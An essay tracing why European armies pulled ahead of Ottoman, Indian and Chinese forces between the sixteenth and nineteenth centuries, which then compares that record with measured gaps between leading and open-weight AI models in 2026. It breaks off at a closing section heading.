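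Before the mid-seventeenth century, European kings had weaker armies of their own, which gave them more freedom to adopt new methods. In 1558 Germans and Swiss made up 70 per cent of the French army. During the Thirty Years' War around 1,500 people owned regiments and competed for contracts, so a ruler who wanted a new method could hire someone who used it. A contractor could become dangerous, as Albrecht von Wallenstein did, but the emperor could end that threat by having one man killed.

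Kadercan's theory explains the politics of the eighteenth century well but is less convincing for the period around 1600. The Janissaries were practising volley fire by 1605, although he says they were already refusing to change their training. They seem to have accepted new ways of fighting as long as their posts and privileges were safe. He notes that the sultans found it much easier to reform the navy and import weapons, neither of which threatened the corps.

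The theory also understates the role of groups other than the soldiers and the sultan in the dispute. Aksan describes the corrupt Janissary payroll as a kind of welfare system for the empire's leading men, and in the revolt of 1703 merchants and religious scholars joined the soldiers.

### Selim III's New Order

Selim III became sultan in 1789, during a losing war against Russia and Austria. He tried to persuade the Janissaries to accept new weapons and tactics. When they refused, he founded a separate force in 1792, the *Nizam-i Cedid* or New Order, with European instructors and its own treasury. It grew from about 2,500 men in 1797 to 9,000 in 1801 and 25,000 by 1806–07, and most Europeans who saw it were impressed.

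Selim had left the old army in place while he built the new one, hoping to abolish it later. This gave the Janissaries fifteen years to recognize the threat. The new treasury also took over revenues that had enriched powerful people, and in 1806 provincial notables helped stop him from extending the force into the Balkans. In May 1807 auxiliary troops guarding the approaches to Istanbul rebelled, and the Janissaries joined them. Selim disbanded the New Order to save his throne. The rebels killed many of its men and deposed him anyway, and he was later murdered.

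Selim had 25,000 trained men but never sent them against the rebels, so poor drill did not cause his fall. He had raised and trained modern infantry within fifteen years, but could not protect it from the people who stood to lose by it.

Mahmud II came to the throne in 1808 and waited eighteen years before attacking the Janissaries. During that time he won over leading religious scholars and many residents of the capital, while the Janissaries split into factions. In June 1826 his artillery destroyed their barracks and killed many of those inside. He then founded a new army on European lines.

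The Ottomans had to remove the Janissaries to reform their army, but doing so in 1826 was not enough. Russia had to remove a similar corps, the Streltsy, who numbered more than 50,000 in 1681 and also opposed reform. Peter the Great destroyed them after a mutiny in 1698, and eleven years later his new army crushed the Swedes at Poltava. Mahmud's new army, by contrast, lost to Russia in 1828–29 and twice to his own governor of Egypt, in 1832 and 1839.

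### Adoption capacity and money

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general explanation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). As Kadercan summarises it, a new way of fighting requires a state to spend money and reorganise its forces. States that cannot do both adopt it late or not at all. Horowitz's cases are more recent, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, but his reasoning fits the spread of firearms. A musket cost little, and a state could give one to almost any soldier it already had. Building a drilled army required a permanent payroll and new officers, and often meant pushing aside the men who had run the old one.

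Kadercan accepts this for the nineteenth century but not for the sixteenth and seventeenth, when the Ottomans had both the money and a disciplined infantry corps. Estimates of state revenue per head in silver, by the economic historians Kıvanç Karaman and Şevket Pamuk, broadly support him. Early in the sixteenth century, the Ottoman central government collected about as much per head as England's did. By the 1780s, Russia collected three or four times as much per head as the Ottomans, France about ten times and Britain at least twenty times.

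These ratios exaggerate the gap in military strength, because silver bought more labour in Ottoman lands than in Britain. They also include only the tax that reached the central treasury. Many Ottoman subjects paid much more, but tax farmers, who bought the right to collect taxes, kept much of the difference. Aksan finds that after about 1700 this system made parts of the empire richer while the state's income fell. The government responded by paying the Janissaries in debased coin, and they mutinied repeatedly. Lack of money made the army more hostile to reform, so the two explanations are hard to separate in the eighteenth century.

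Britain and the Dutch Republic had another advantage over richer kings. Parrott and Ágoston explain that the two states could borrow at lower interest and on terms they could sustain, and that their wealthier classes paid more tax. Good credit helped a government keep its regiments together through a bad year. France had less of this advantage, yet in the war of 1688–97 it maintained up to 340,000 soldiers, several times as many as any European state had maintained fifty years earlier.

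Money alone did not make a good army, and the states that raised it were not always efficient. Russia's system was expensive and corrupt. According to Parrott and Ágoston, the tsars won the nobles' support for a huge conscript army by keeping the peasants in permanent serfdom and letting nobles dominate the officer corps.

### Egypt's new army

Mehmet Ali, also known as Muhammad Ali, governed Egypt from 1805, nominally on the sultan's behalf. His army is the best test of these explanations because he began about thirty years after Selim, in a province of the same empire, and succeeded.

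Egypt had its own entrenched military elite, the Mamluks, who had long controlled the country. Mehmet Ali had their leaders massacred in 1811. When he tried to drill his own Albanian troops in 1815, they mutinied and looted Cairo, and he dropped the plan. He then sent many of his unruly soldiers to distant wars and trained new ones at Aswan, hundreds of kilometres up the Nile. A French veteran, Joseph Sève, began training the officers there around 1820. Mehmet Ali first filled the ranks with captives from Sudan, most of whom soon died, and in 1822 he began conscripting Egyptian peasants.

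He also controlled far more of his country's wealth than Selim had. He abolished tax farming, took over most of the farmland and made peasants sell cotton and other crops to the government at low prices. He sold the crops abroad at a profit. This paid for foreign officers, arms factories and an army that reached about 130,000 men in the mid-1830s. Egypt had perhaps five million people, so roughly one in forty was a soldier.

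The three new armies had very different results:

| Ruler | Army begun | What happened to the old troops | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim III | 1792 | Stayed in the capital | Disbanded in 1807 |
| Mehmet Ali | About 1820 | Massacred or sent away beforehand | Beat the Ottomans in 1832 and 1839 |
| Mahmud II | 1826 | Destroyed at the same time | Lost to Russia and Egypt |

Mehmet Ali's son Ibrahim defeated the main Ottoman army at Konya, in Anatolia, in December 1832, about twelve years after training began at Aswan. Mahmud had started his new army only six years before Konya, and he relied much less on foreign instructors. But the Egyptians won again at Nezib in 1839, when Mahmud's army was thirteen years old, so lack of time does not explain that defeat well. Aksan points to the army's command, in which favour still counted for more than merit.

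In *Importing the European Army* (1990), David Ralston compares Egypt, the Ottoman Empire, Russia, China and Japan. He argues that rulers who wanted only a better army found themselves changing taxes, administration and education too. This happened to Mehmet Ali in Egypt, where many peasants blinded themselves in one eye or cut off a finger to escape conscription. His army could beat the sultan's, but in 1840 it could not hold Syria against Britain, Austria and the Ottomans together. The settlement of 1841 limited it to 18,000 men in peacetime.

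### What culture can explain

The difference between Cairo and Istanbul lay in their rulers' control over money and over their old soldiers. Mehmet Ali in Cairo and Selim in Istanbul were both Ottoman Muslims who admired European armies, so the oldest explanation, that Muslim rulers were too conservative or too proud to learn from Christians, cannot account for the difference.

Religion does not explain why reform or resistance won in Istanbul, because both sides used religious arguments. After Selim's fall, the Janissaries got the religious authorities to rule that his reforms violated religious law. Mahmud named his new force the Trained Victorious Soldiers of Muhammad, partly to forestall the same charge. Much earlier, the printer İbrahim Müteferrika had argued for military change as a way to revive Muslim power.

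European soldiers could be just as attached to old habits. The English writer Thomas Digges proposed volley fire in 1579 but complained that most military men mocked anything different from their own customs. Justus Lipsius, Maurice's former teacher and one of the leading scholars in Europe, advised commanders to rely on pikes, javelins, shields and catapults. Maurice rejected his advice on guns but kept experimenting with Roman shields.

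Culture did matter for taxation. Parrott and Ágoston find that European governments, whatever their form, tried to raise as much money as they could for war, while Ming and Qing officials saw low taxes as a mark of good rule. The officials' view came from political tradition rather than a general Asian attitude. At its height, the Mughal Empire took up to half of the crop and spent about 80 per cent of its budget on the military.

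### Asian discipline and supply

For most of the period, Asian states did not need to import discipline from Europe. Parrott and Ágoston argue that European officers did not match Middle Eastern and Asian standards in training, controlling and feeding troops until the later seventeenth century. China and Korea examined men for military posts. Mughal emperors could promote or demote officers through 33 ranks. Chinese governments gave merchants licences to sell salt and tea, both state monopolies, in return for supplying distant armies. The Habsburg general Montecuccoli, by contrast, thought no commander could realistically manage more than 30,000 men on campaign.

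Asian armies also did not need Europeans to teach them to fire in turn, as Qi Jiguang's manual of 1560 shows. They were slow to adopt the whole system that European armies had put together by about 1700, which combined flintlock infantry in thin lines, bayonets, mobile field guns and a steady income to pay for them. A state with a large and respected army had more to dismantle before it could build such a system. Sindhia avoided this problem in India by adding his new battalions to his existing cavalry.

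An army could also keep its muskets but lose its discipline. Parrott and Ágoston describe officer corps in France, China, Persia and South-East Asia that began well and then filled up with favourites and men who had inherited their posts. The Janissaries were an extreme case. They still practised regularly in 1604, but by the later eighteenth century their rolls listed 400,000 names, and Kadercan estimates that only 20,000 to 50,000 were active soldiers.

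## When did Asian powers fall behind Europe?

Until the later seventeenth century, Asian armies were at least as well trained and supplied as European ones. But in 1842 China, the world's most populous state, accepted peace terms from a British fleet carrying about 10,000 soldiers. Historians call this shift the great military divergence, and some date it three centuries earlier than others do.

In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Tonio Andrade describes an early Chinese lag in the late fifteenth century, then a long period of rough parity and finally the great divergence. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority in Asia until they industrialised. Other historians fall between these positions or date the advantage earlier:

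| Historian | When Europeans were clearly ahead | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Parker | From the sixteenth century in ships and forts; worldwide by 1775 | Warships, bastioned fortresses, volley fire |
| Hoffman | By the late seventeenth century, if not before | Falling weapon prices, Asian demand for European experts |
| Andrade | After about 1700, and overwhelmingly by 1839–42 | Wars between East Asian and European forces |
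| Parrott and Ágoston | After 1750, and above all after 1810 | Technology, resources and administration |
| Sharman | The nineteenth century | Weakness of the European forces sent to Asia |

The dates differ partly because these writers compare different European forces. Parker and Hoffman look mainly at the best that European states could do at home and at sea, while Sharman looks at the forces that reached Asia. Those forces were usually small, had little of the drilled infantry Parker describes, and relied on local allies.

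### The early gap and the age of parity

Andrade's early gap was in cannon design. Imperial & Global Forum's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), a review of the book, explains that European armies of the late 1400s introduced what Andrade calls the "classic gun", which had a longer barrel than Chinese guns, fired iron balls and was easier to load. China fought fewer wars at that time, so its cannon makers had less reason to experiment. The gap did not last, because Chinese workshops were copying Portuguese breech-loaders by the mid-1520s. Andrade dates rough parity from about 1550 to 1700.

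Parker bases his case for an earlier and permanent advantage partly on the land Europeans controlled by 1775. He lists Siberia, most of the Americas, the Philippines, and parts of Africa and South Asia. Bengal had belonged to a major Asian empire, but most of the rest had not, and European conquest in the Americas owed much to disease. The amount of land Europeans held is therefore poor evidence of how a European army would have done against a Chinese or Ottoman one.

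His naval evidence is stronger. He thinks the Dutch admiral who beat a Spanish fleet in 1639 would have understood the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, because both battles depended on lines of sailing ships firing broadsides. If so, Europeans had found the best way to fight under sail by the mid-seventeenth century and kept that lead for 150 years. They also had little competition from Asia. Parrott and Ágoston note that China gave up its great ocean-going fleets after 1433, and that Asian states seem to have lost any ambition to control the open ocean.

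The evidence on forts comes from Albazin, on the Amur, where a better Russian fort made the Qing victory slower and harder but did not prevent it. After the Qing took Albazin in 1685, the Russians returned and rebuilt it under a Prussian expert. The next year it held out for months until the besiegers withdrew, but most of the defenders died, and Russia gave the place up by treaty in 1689.

### Taiwan, 1661–62

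The Dutch East India Company had held part of Taiwan since 1624. In April 1661 Zheng Chenggong, a commander loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty, landed there with about 25,000 men to secure a base against the Qing. The Dutch had roughly 1,200 soldiers, most of them in Fort Zeelandia, a bastioned fortress on the coast.

The fighting tested all three advantages that Parker describes. The Dutch were most confident in their musketry. Captain Thomas Pedel marched out with 240 musketeers, expecting the Chinese to run after a volley or two. The Chinese troops kept advancing in good order while another party attacked from the side, and Pedel and about half his men died.

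The fortress did much better. When Zheng bombarded it in May, guns on the bastions hit his exposed batteries from more than one direction and caused heavy losses. He gave up the assault and tried to starve the garrison out instead. Dutch ships could outgun Chinese junks in deep water and sail closer to the wind, but when a relief fleet attacked in the shallows in September, it lost two ships and had to withdraw.

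In December a German sergeant deserted to Zheng and advised him to capture a small redoubt on a hill above the fort. Chinese cannon wrecked the redoubt in one day in January, and the Dutch governor surrendered on 1 February 1662, after a siege of nine months.

Andrade, who wrote an earlier book on this war, concludes that the two sides were about equal in cannon, handguns and drill, but that the Dutch had an advantage in their fortress and ships. The course of the siege fits this conclusion. Zheng's victory is weaker evidence of parity, because he outnumbered the Dutch about twenty to one and was much closer to his supplies. Still, the Dutch needed a fortress to survive against those numbers, so they had no general superiority on land.

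### India moves first

In 1686 the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire over trade. It lost, and in 1690 it had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. This is good evidence for Sharman's argument. The Company could capture Mughal merchant ships, but its soldiers could not protect its trading posts from a Mughal army.

Sixty years later the balance in India had changed. Near Madras in 1746, about a thousand French and Indian infantry under French command, armed with flintlocks and bayonets, defeated the local nawab's army of perhaps 10,000 men. The Company won similar victories over much larger armies in Bengal in 1757 and 1764, though bribery did much to decide the 1757 battle.

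Sharman can reply that most of the "European" soldiers in these wars were Indians, and that Indian taxes and bankers paid for much of the fighting. Both points are true, so the new advantage came from a way of organising infantry that Indian rulers could also adopt. In 1780 the army of Mysore, in southern India, destroyed a British force of more than 3,000 men. Sindhia's battalions later came close to matching the Company's.

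Asian powers fell behind Europe at different times. *Horses, guns and governments* (Roy 2012) compares the Ottoman, Safavid, Mughal and Manchu (Qing) empires and treats all four as major powers before industrialisation began around 1800. That date fits the Qing, but the Safavids had lost their capital to Afghan rebels in 1722, and by 1760 the Mughal emperor controlled little outside Delhi. In open battle, Indian armies were behind European ones by the 1740s, and Ottoman armies were behind by the early 1770s. The Qing fought no major European army between the 1680s and 1839, so nobody can say exactly when they fell behind.

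### The Opium War

In 1839 Chinese officials at Canton seized and destroyed British merchants' opium, and Britain sent an expedition to demand compensation. In January 1841 the expedition attacked the forts at Chuenpi, which guarded the river below Canton. The British had no men killed, while the Chinese lost nearly 300. By the usual count, British forces had about 70 men killed in battle during the whole war.

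One of the ships at Chuenpi in 1841 was the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that needed only about five or six feet of water. Shallow water had protected Zheng's men from Dutch warships in 1661, but the *Nemesis* could cross such water whatever the wind, and could tow other vessels. It also blew up a war junk with a rocket, of a type British engineers had developed after facing Mysore's rockets.

Steamers support Sharman's date, because they were a product of industry. Andrade gives more weight to improvements that began earlier. In 1742 the English mathematician Benjamin Robins described how to measure a musket ball's speed by firing it into a heavy hanging block and recording how far the block swung. A ball of a twelfth of a pound travelling at 1,700 feet a second starts a 56-pound block moving at about 2.5 feet a second, which is slow enough to measure. Robins showed that air slowed a ball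 far more than earlier theory had assumed. European gunners could then use experiments to work out how long a barrel should be and how much powder it needed.

Jeremy Black, reviewing Andrade's book in World History Connected, suspects it gives too much weight to European changes in land warfare before the mid-nineteenth century. He also wants more attention to long-range naval operations. The Opium War partly supports his view, since the British chose where to fight by moving their army along the coast. But most of their warships were still wooden sailing ships, and most of their infantry carried flintlocks. The British would probably have won the coastal battles without steam.

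Steamers mattered most in the summer of 1842, when they towed sailing warships up the Yangzi. The British captured Zhenjiang, on the Grand Canal, which carried grain north towards Beijing, and the Qing made peace in August. Industrial technology had made it much easier for the British to use their already large military advantage far inland.

British infantry weapons were also changing during the war. In May 1841, villagers near Canton surrounded a company of Indian soldiers who could hardly fire because a rainstorm had soaked their flintlocks. Marines rescued the company with new percussion muskets, which worked in the rain because they used a small explosive cap instead of a flint.

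### Hoffman's prices

If European weapons improved gradually for centuries, the improvement should appear in other records besides those of battles. The falling weapon prices that Hoffman collected are one such record. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* turns them into a yearly rate of improvement by setting each price against the cost of labour, metal, wood and capital:

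ln(*weapon price* / *input costs*) = *a* − *bt*

Here *t* is the year, *a* is a constant, and *b* is the yearly rate of productivity growth. If weapons become cheaper while their inputs do not, makers must be getting more out of the same resources. The rate was 0.6 per cent for French artillery between 1463 and 1785, and 0.8 per cent for English pistols between 1556 and 1706. Productivity in large parts of a pre-industrial economy usually grew by no more than 0.1 per cent a year.

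With productivity growing at 0.6 per cent a year, French founders in 1785 could make about seven times as much artillery from the same resources as in 1463. Part of this gain came from replacing bronze with cast iron, which Indian founders could not use for large guns. The evidence is thinner for handguns. Estimated productivity growth for French muskets is only 0.1 per cent a year, and the true rate could easily be zero. A second test, which compares weapon prices with those of nails and spades, gives 1.6 per cent a year for English muskets, but that figure is based on seven prices.

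Prices miss improvements in the weapon itself, so Hoffman also estimates how many successful shots a French infantryman could fire:

| Date | Shots a minute per gun | Misfires | Infantry with guns | Successful shots a minute per infantryman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 1700 | 1 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 |
| 1750 | 3 | 33% | 100% | 2.00 |

This is a tenfold rise in 150 years, or 1.5 per cent a year, and it came from several improvements. The bayonet let musketeers do without pikemen, which made it practical to give every infantryman a gun. That change raised the figure two and a half times. Fewer misfires raised it by another third, and faster loading, with ramrods and paper cartridges, then tripled the result.

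These figures help reconcile Hoffman with Parrott and Ágoston, who find no revolutionary improvement in guns between 1450 and 1850. Modest changes could add up to a large gap if one side adopted all of them and the other did not. If a Chinese matchlock in 1840 performed like a French one in 1600, it would have fired one successful shot every two minutes, while a European flintlock of 1750 fired four in the same time. Many Qing soldiers also still carried bows.

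Kang (2025), in *Global History and the Measures of Early Modern Technology*, objects to comparing regions with such productivity measures, because East Asian armies used guns differently and valued marksmanship even with smoothbores. Counting shots leaves out a Korean musketeer's careful aim. Korea had also replaced the archers in its units with musketeers by 1708, so it had made one of the French gains without the bayonet. Kang's objection makes Hoffman's numbers a poor measure of the gap in 1650. It matters much less for the Qing in 1840, when their opponents fired several times as fast and had far better artillery.

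Hoffman has no Asian prices, so his data cannot show when Asian powers fell behind. The data suggest, however, that European gunmakers were improving so fast that any rival who stopped improving for a few decades would have fallen behind.

### Why fighting made guns better

Europeans fought one another constantly, and historians have long thought that this competition improved their weapons. Hoffman finds this explanation incomplete, because rulers elsewhere also competed but did not develop guns as far. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* he uses a simple model to identify which kinds of competition improve weapons.

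Two rulers fight for a prize worth *P*, such as a province or a reputation for glory. The first buys *z*₁ units of military effort at a cost of *c*₁ each, and the second buys *z*₂ units at *c*₂ each. The first ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂). He chooses *z*₁ to make his expected winnings minus his costs as large as possible:

*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁

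The second ruler does the same. An extra unit is worth buying until the added chance of winning is worth no more than the unit costs. For the first ruler that point comes when *Pz*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₁, and for the second when *Pz*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₂. Adding the two equations gives

*z*₁ + *z*₂ = *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If two rulers compete for a prize worth 100 and each pays 1 per unit of effort, they buy 50 units in total. Each can expect to gain 25 after paying for his share. If the second ruler's cost rises to 4 per unit, total effort falls to 20 units and his expected gain falls to 4. Going to war also has a fixed cost, such as setting up a navy or a tax office. If the fixed cost is more than 4, the second ruler stays out and there is no war.

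Hoffman then adds learning by doing. Each unit of effort is another chance to find a better way of making or using weapons, and rivals copy whatever works. Weapons therefore improve fastest where rulers value victory highly, can raise men and money easily, and face opponents of about their own strength. The weapons of a ruler who is much stronger than his neighbours will stagnate, although he may keep the peace.

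The model fits Europe, where no king could subdue all the others. Daudin (2016), reviewing Hoffman's later book, summarises war there as high-reward and low-risk for rulers. But he points out that in the model both sides fight for the same valuable prize, while Hoffman writes in his history that the prize's value depended on the ruler and that European monarchs especially prized glory. If European kings wanted victory more than other rulers did, the model takes much of the answer for granted.

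Indian states fought constantly in the eighteenth century but still imported their new military methods from Europeans. This is a problem for any theory that explains military innovation by frequent war. Hoffman's answer is that Indian rulers had trouble raising money and men, so they put less total effort into war, and learned less from it, than the number of wars suggests.

### Chase and the steppe horsemen

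Guns also improved only if rulers spent money on them. Kenneth Chase, whose view of Ming infantry Noordam disputes, argued more broadly that many rulers had good reason not to. Horse archers from the steppe could outrun infantry and cannon, had no city walls to batter, and could retreat until a slow army ran out of food. States that faced them needed cavalry, and early handguns were nearly impossible to reload on horseback. Western Europe and Japan faced no serious threat from the steppe, which Chase sees as the reason both used early firearms so much.

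Evidence from Russia and Persia supports his argument. Parrott and Ágoston describe a sixteenth-century Russian army that consisted mostly of light cavalry and fought like the Tatars on its borders. Russia was a Christian state with easy access to European gunmakers, so the enemies it faced explain its way of fighting better than its culture does. Persia's Safavid army also relied on cavalry, and aimed more to frighten enemies into paying tribute than to capture towns.

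Chase's theory only partly fits the Ottomans. They bordered both kinds of enemy and built a powerful artillery for their wars in Hungary, as Chase would expect. But their victory over Persian cavalry at Chaldiran is evidence that early firearms could beat horsemen who attacked a prepared position. The theory also cannot explain why the Ottomans fell behind after 1700, when their main enemies were the infantry armies of Austria and Russia.

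If nearness to the steppe slowed the adoption of guns, they should have caught on first in southern India, and cannon did appear first in the Deccan. By the mid-sixteenth century large bodies of infantry with muskets were shaping warfare there, while the Mughals in the north combined musketeers with masses of mounted archers. But the Deccan was also closer to the ports where Turkish and Portuguese gunners arrived, which may explain its lead. Babur and the Marathas also don't fit the pattern. Babur came from a family of Central Asian horsemen, yet he brought gunners into India from the north-west. The Marathas came from the Deccan, yet they later fought the Mughals mostly with light cavalry.

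Chase's argument is a reasonable explanation of why some states used early guns less, but it does not explain the great divergence. The Qing destroyed the Zunghars, the last strong nomadic power on their border, in the late 1750s. Chinese firearms should have improved after that if steppe horsemen had been holding them back. Instead, Qing gunnery began to stagnate.

### Why the gap reopened

The gap of the early sixteenth century closed within a few decades, so European improvement alone cannot explain why the later gap grew so large. China copied the breech-loader within two or three years, but its soldiers still carried matchlocks in 1840, about 140 years after European armies adopted the flintlock. European weapons kept improving throughout that time, but Chinese workshops had stopped copying them.

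Peace is the simplest explanation for Japan's long neglect of the flintlock, and also the best one for the rest of East Asia. Parrott and Ágoston find that Korean musketry withered in the long peace after 1637. China's peace came later and was less complete. After the 1750s the Qing still fought in Burma, Vietnam and Nepal, and took about eight years to suppress a large rebellion that began in 1796. But none of these enemies threatened the dynasty with better guns. In Hoffman's terms, the Qing had no rival close enough in strength to make them spend heavily on improvement.

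The Opium War supports this explanation. Once the Chinese were fighting an enemy with much better weapons, officials bought foreign guns and had craftsmen build ships with paddle wheels that men turned by hand, for lack of steam engines. One official began casting cannon in reusable iron moulds, which saved the weeks that a clay mould took to dry. China could still experiment, but it was now trying to catch up in the middle of a war.

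Indian rulers kept fighting and quickly bought or copied European weapons, so peace cannot explain what happened in India. The Mughal Empire broke up after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, and its provinces became rival states. This let the East India Company join their wars as an ally and take territory as its reward. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, one of the richest provinces in India. From then on the Company could pay a large Indian army out of Indian revenue, so it could lose battles against Mysore and the Marathas and keep fighting.

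## How far does the firearms record bear on AI leads?

Military gaps between Europe and Asia opened and closed over decades. Evaluators of artificial intelligence now measure gaps in months. They look mainly at the lead of American companies over Chinese companies, and at the lead of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The two gaps overlap because the leading American companies keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies publish many of theirs.

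### Four to eight months behind

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a comparison published in May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best models of any kind, on average, over the first five months of that year. For each day, it looked for the most recent date on which no model in the world had been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

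*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute, examines how well AI models can break into computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that the American company Anthropic released four months earlier. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

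The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates its cyber skills as equal to those of Opus 4.6, but rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2. The agreement on cyber skills is more credible because the two bodies used different tests. In April, however, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

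In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes as a rival to the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says the lead is gone, partly because Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. A follower can catch up in one skill and remain behind in another, just as the Ottomans copied a method of bombardment within a year but took ninety years to adopt the flintlock.

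Newer estimates of the lag are no lower. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

### What the measurements miss

All these figures compare models that outsiders could test. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, because leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Historians have a similar problem with early guns, because the first surviving mention of a weapon usually comes after its first use. With AI, outsiders mostly underestimate the leader's progress, since Chinese companies have more reason than the leader to release a model that makes them look close behind.

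Some tests also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, and the results for GLM-5.2 suggest that this affects scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, it scored 75 per cent against 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 42 per cent against 78. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap would then become nearly eight months. The post adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the testers run Chinese models through outside companies that serve them badly.

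News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. These percentages are a poor guide to how far behind anyone is. If one model solves 97 per cent of the problems in a test and another solves 94 per cent, the gap is only three points, but the second model fails twice as often. Scores on an easy test also have to converge as both models approach 100 per cent.

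Even a good measurement of an AI lead in months describes only the past. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the time since the leader passed the follower's present level from the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. Historians can measure the second kind of lag for guns because they know when the followers caught up, but AI evaluators can measure only the first. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautions that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag cannot predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

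### How a short lag can be a large lead

A lag of a few months sounds trivial beside the Ottomans' ninety years. But the lead it gives also depends on how fast the technology is improving. If its performance doubles at a steady rate,

*lead* = 2^(*lag* / *doubling time*).

Hoffman's estimate of 1.5 per cent a year for French infantry fire amounts to a doubling every 47 years or so. The table sets this beside two assumed rates for AI:

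| Technology | Doubling time | Lag | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| French infantry fire, 1600–1750 | 47 years | 30 years | 1.6 times |
| French infantry fire, 1600–1750 | 47 years | 90 years | 3.8 times |
| AI, slower case | 8 months | 4 months | 1.4 times |
| AI, faster case | 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| AI, faster case | 4 months | 7 months | 3.4 times |

In the faster case, a four-month lag in AI gives a larger lead than a thirty-year lag in infantry fire. But Hoffman counted successful shots per minute, while a doubling in AI might refer to the length of task a model can finish. Nobody knows how much military or economic power the ability to finish longer tasks adds, so the comparison shows only that a short lag can mean a large lead.

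By the same formula, a shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller lead. Suppose AI performance used to double every eight months, and the followers were eight months behind. If it now doubles every four months and the followers are four months behind, the leader is still twice as good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about Moonshot's model in *On Kimi K3*. He thinks the model is probably six months behind, which is fewer months than before, but writes that "the months are denser now".

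### Copying a gun and copying a model

The smiths on Tanegashima had a Portuguese matchlock to examine and still could not work out how to close the barrel. An AI company usually can't examine a rival's closed model, but it can put millions of questions to it and train its own model on the answers, a practice the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models.

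Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The evidence on distillation is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the method. Small models also learn less from a stronger model than larger ones do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80 per cent on a mathematics competition, and of the smaller models DeepSeek trained with it, the largest scored 73 per cent and the smallest 29 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a gap of several times in computing power, but not ten times. A model also has to learn by trial and error, and training on rivals' answers cannot replace that.

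The process costs little compared with making the original. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can transfer R1's skills to another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A gun buyer had no such shortcut and needed a teacher, like the visiting blacksmith.

The two cases also differ in whether the follower still depends on the leader after learning the technique. Japanese smiths who could cut the screw thread no longer needed the Portuguese, but a company that relies on distillation needs fresh answers from each new generation of its rival's models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not save effort by following the leader closely. With a doubling every four months, the wider gap would raise the American lead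 from about threefold to about tenfold.

American companies could therefore slow their followers by releasing models later. ChinaTalk reasons that if distillation and similar methods save China about six months, and American companies hold each model back six months longer, the balance between the two countries may not change much. Portugal had no such option after selling a matchlock, because the buyer could study it for as long as he liked.

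Open-weight models spread more like the guns that the Mohawks bought. Anyone with enough hardware can use one immediately, but having the file does not enable them to build the next model. Unlike a musket, which rusted and needed powder for every shot, a model file does not wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. Running it does take chips and electricity. AISI stresses that developers cannot withdraw the weights after publishing them and that users can remove the safeguards.

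### Renegades, researchers and stolen weights

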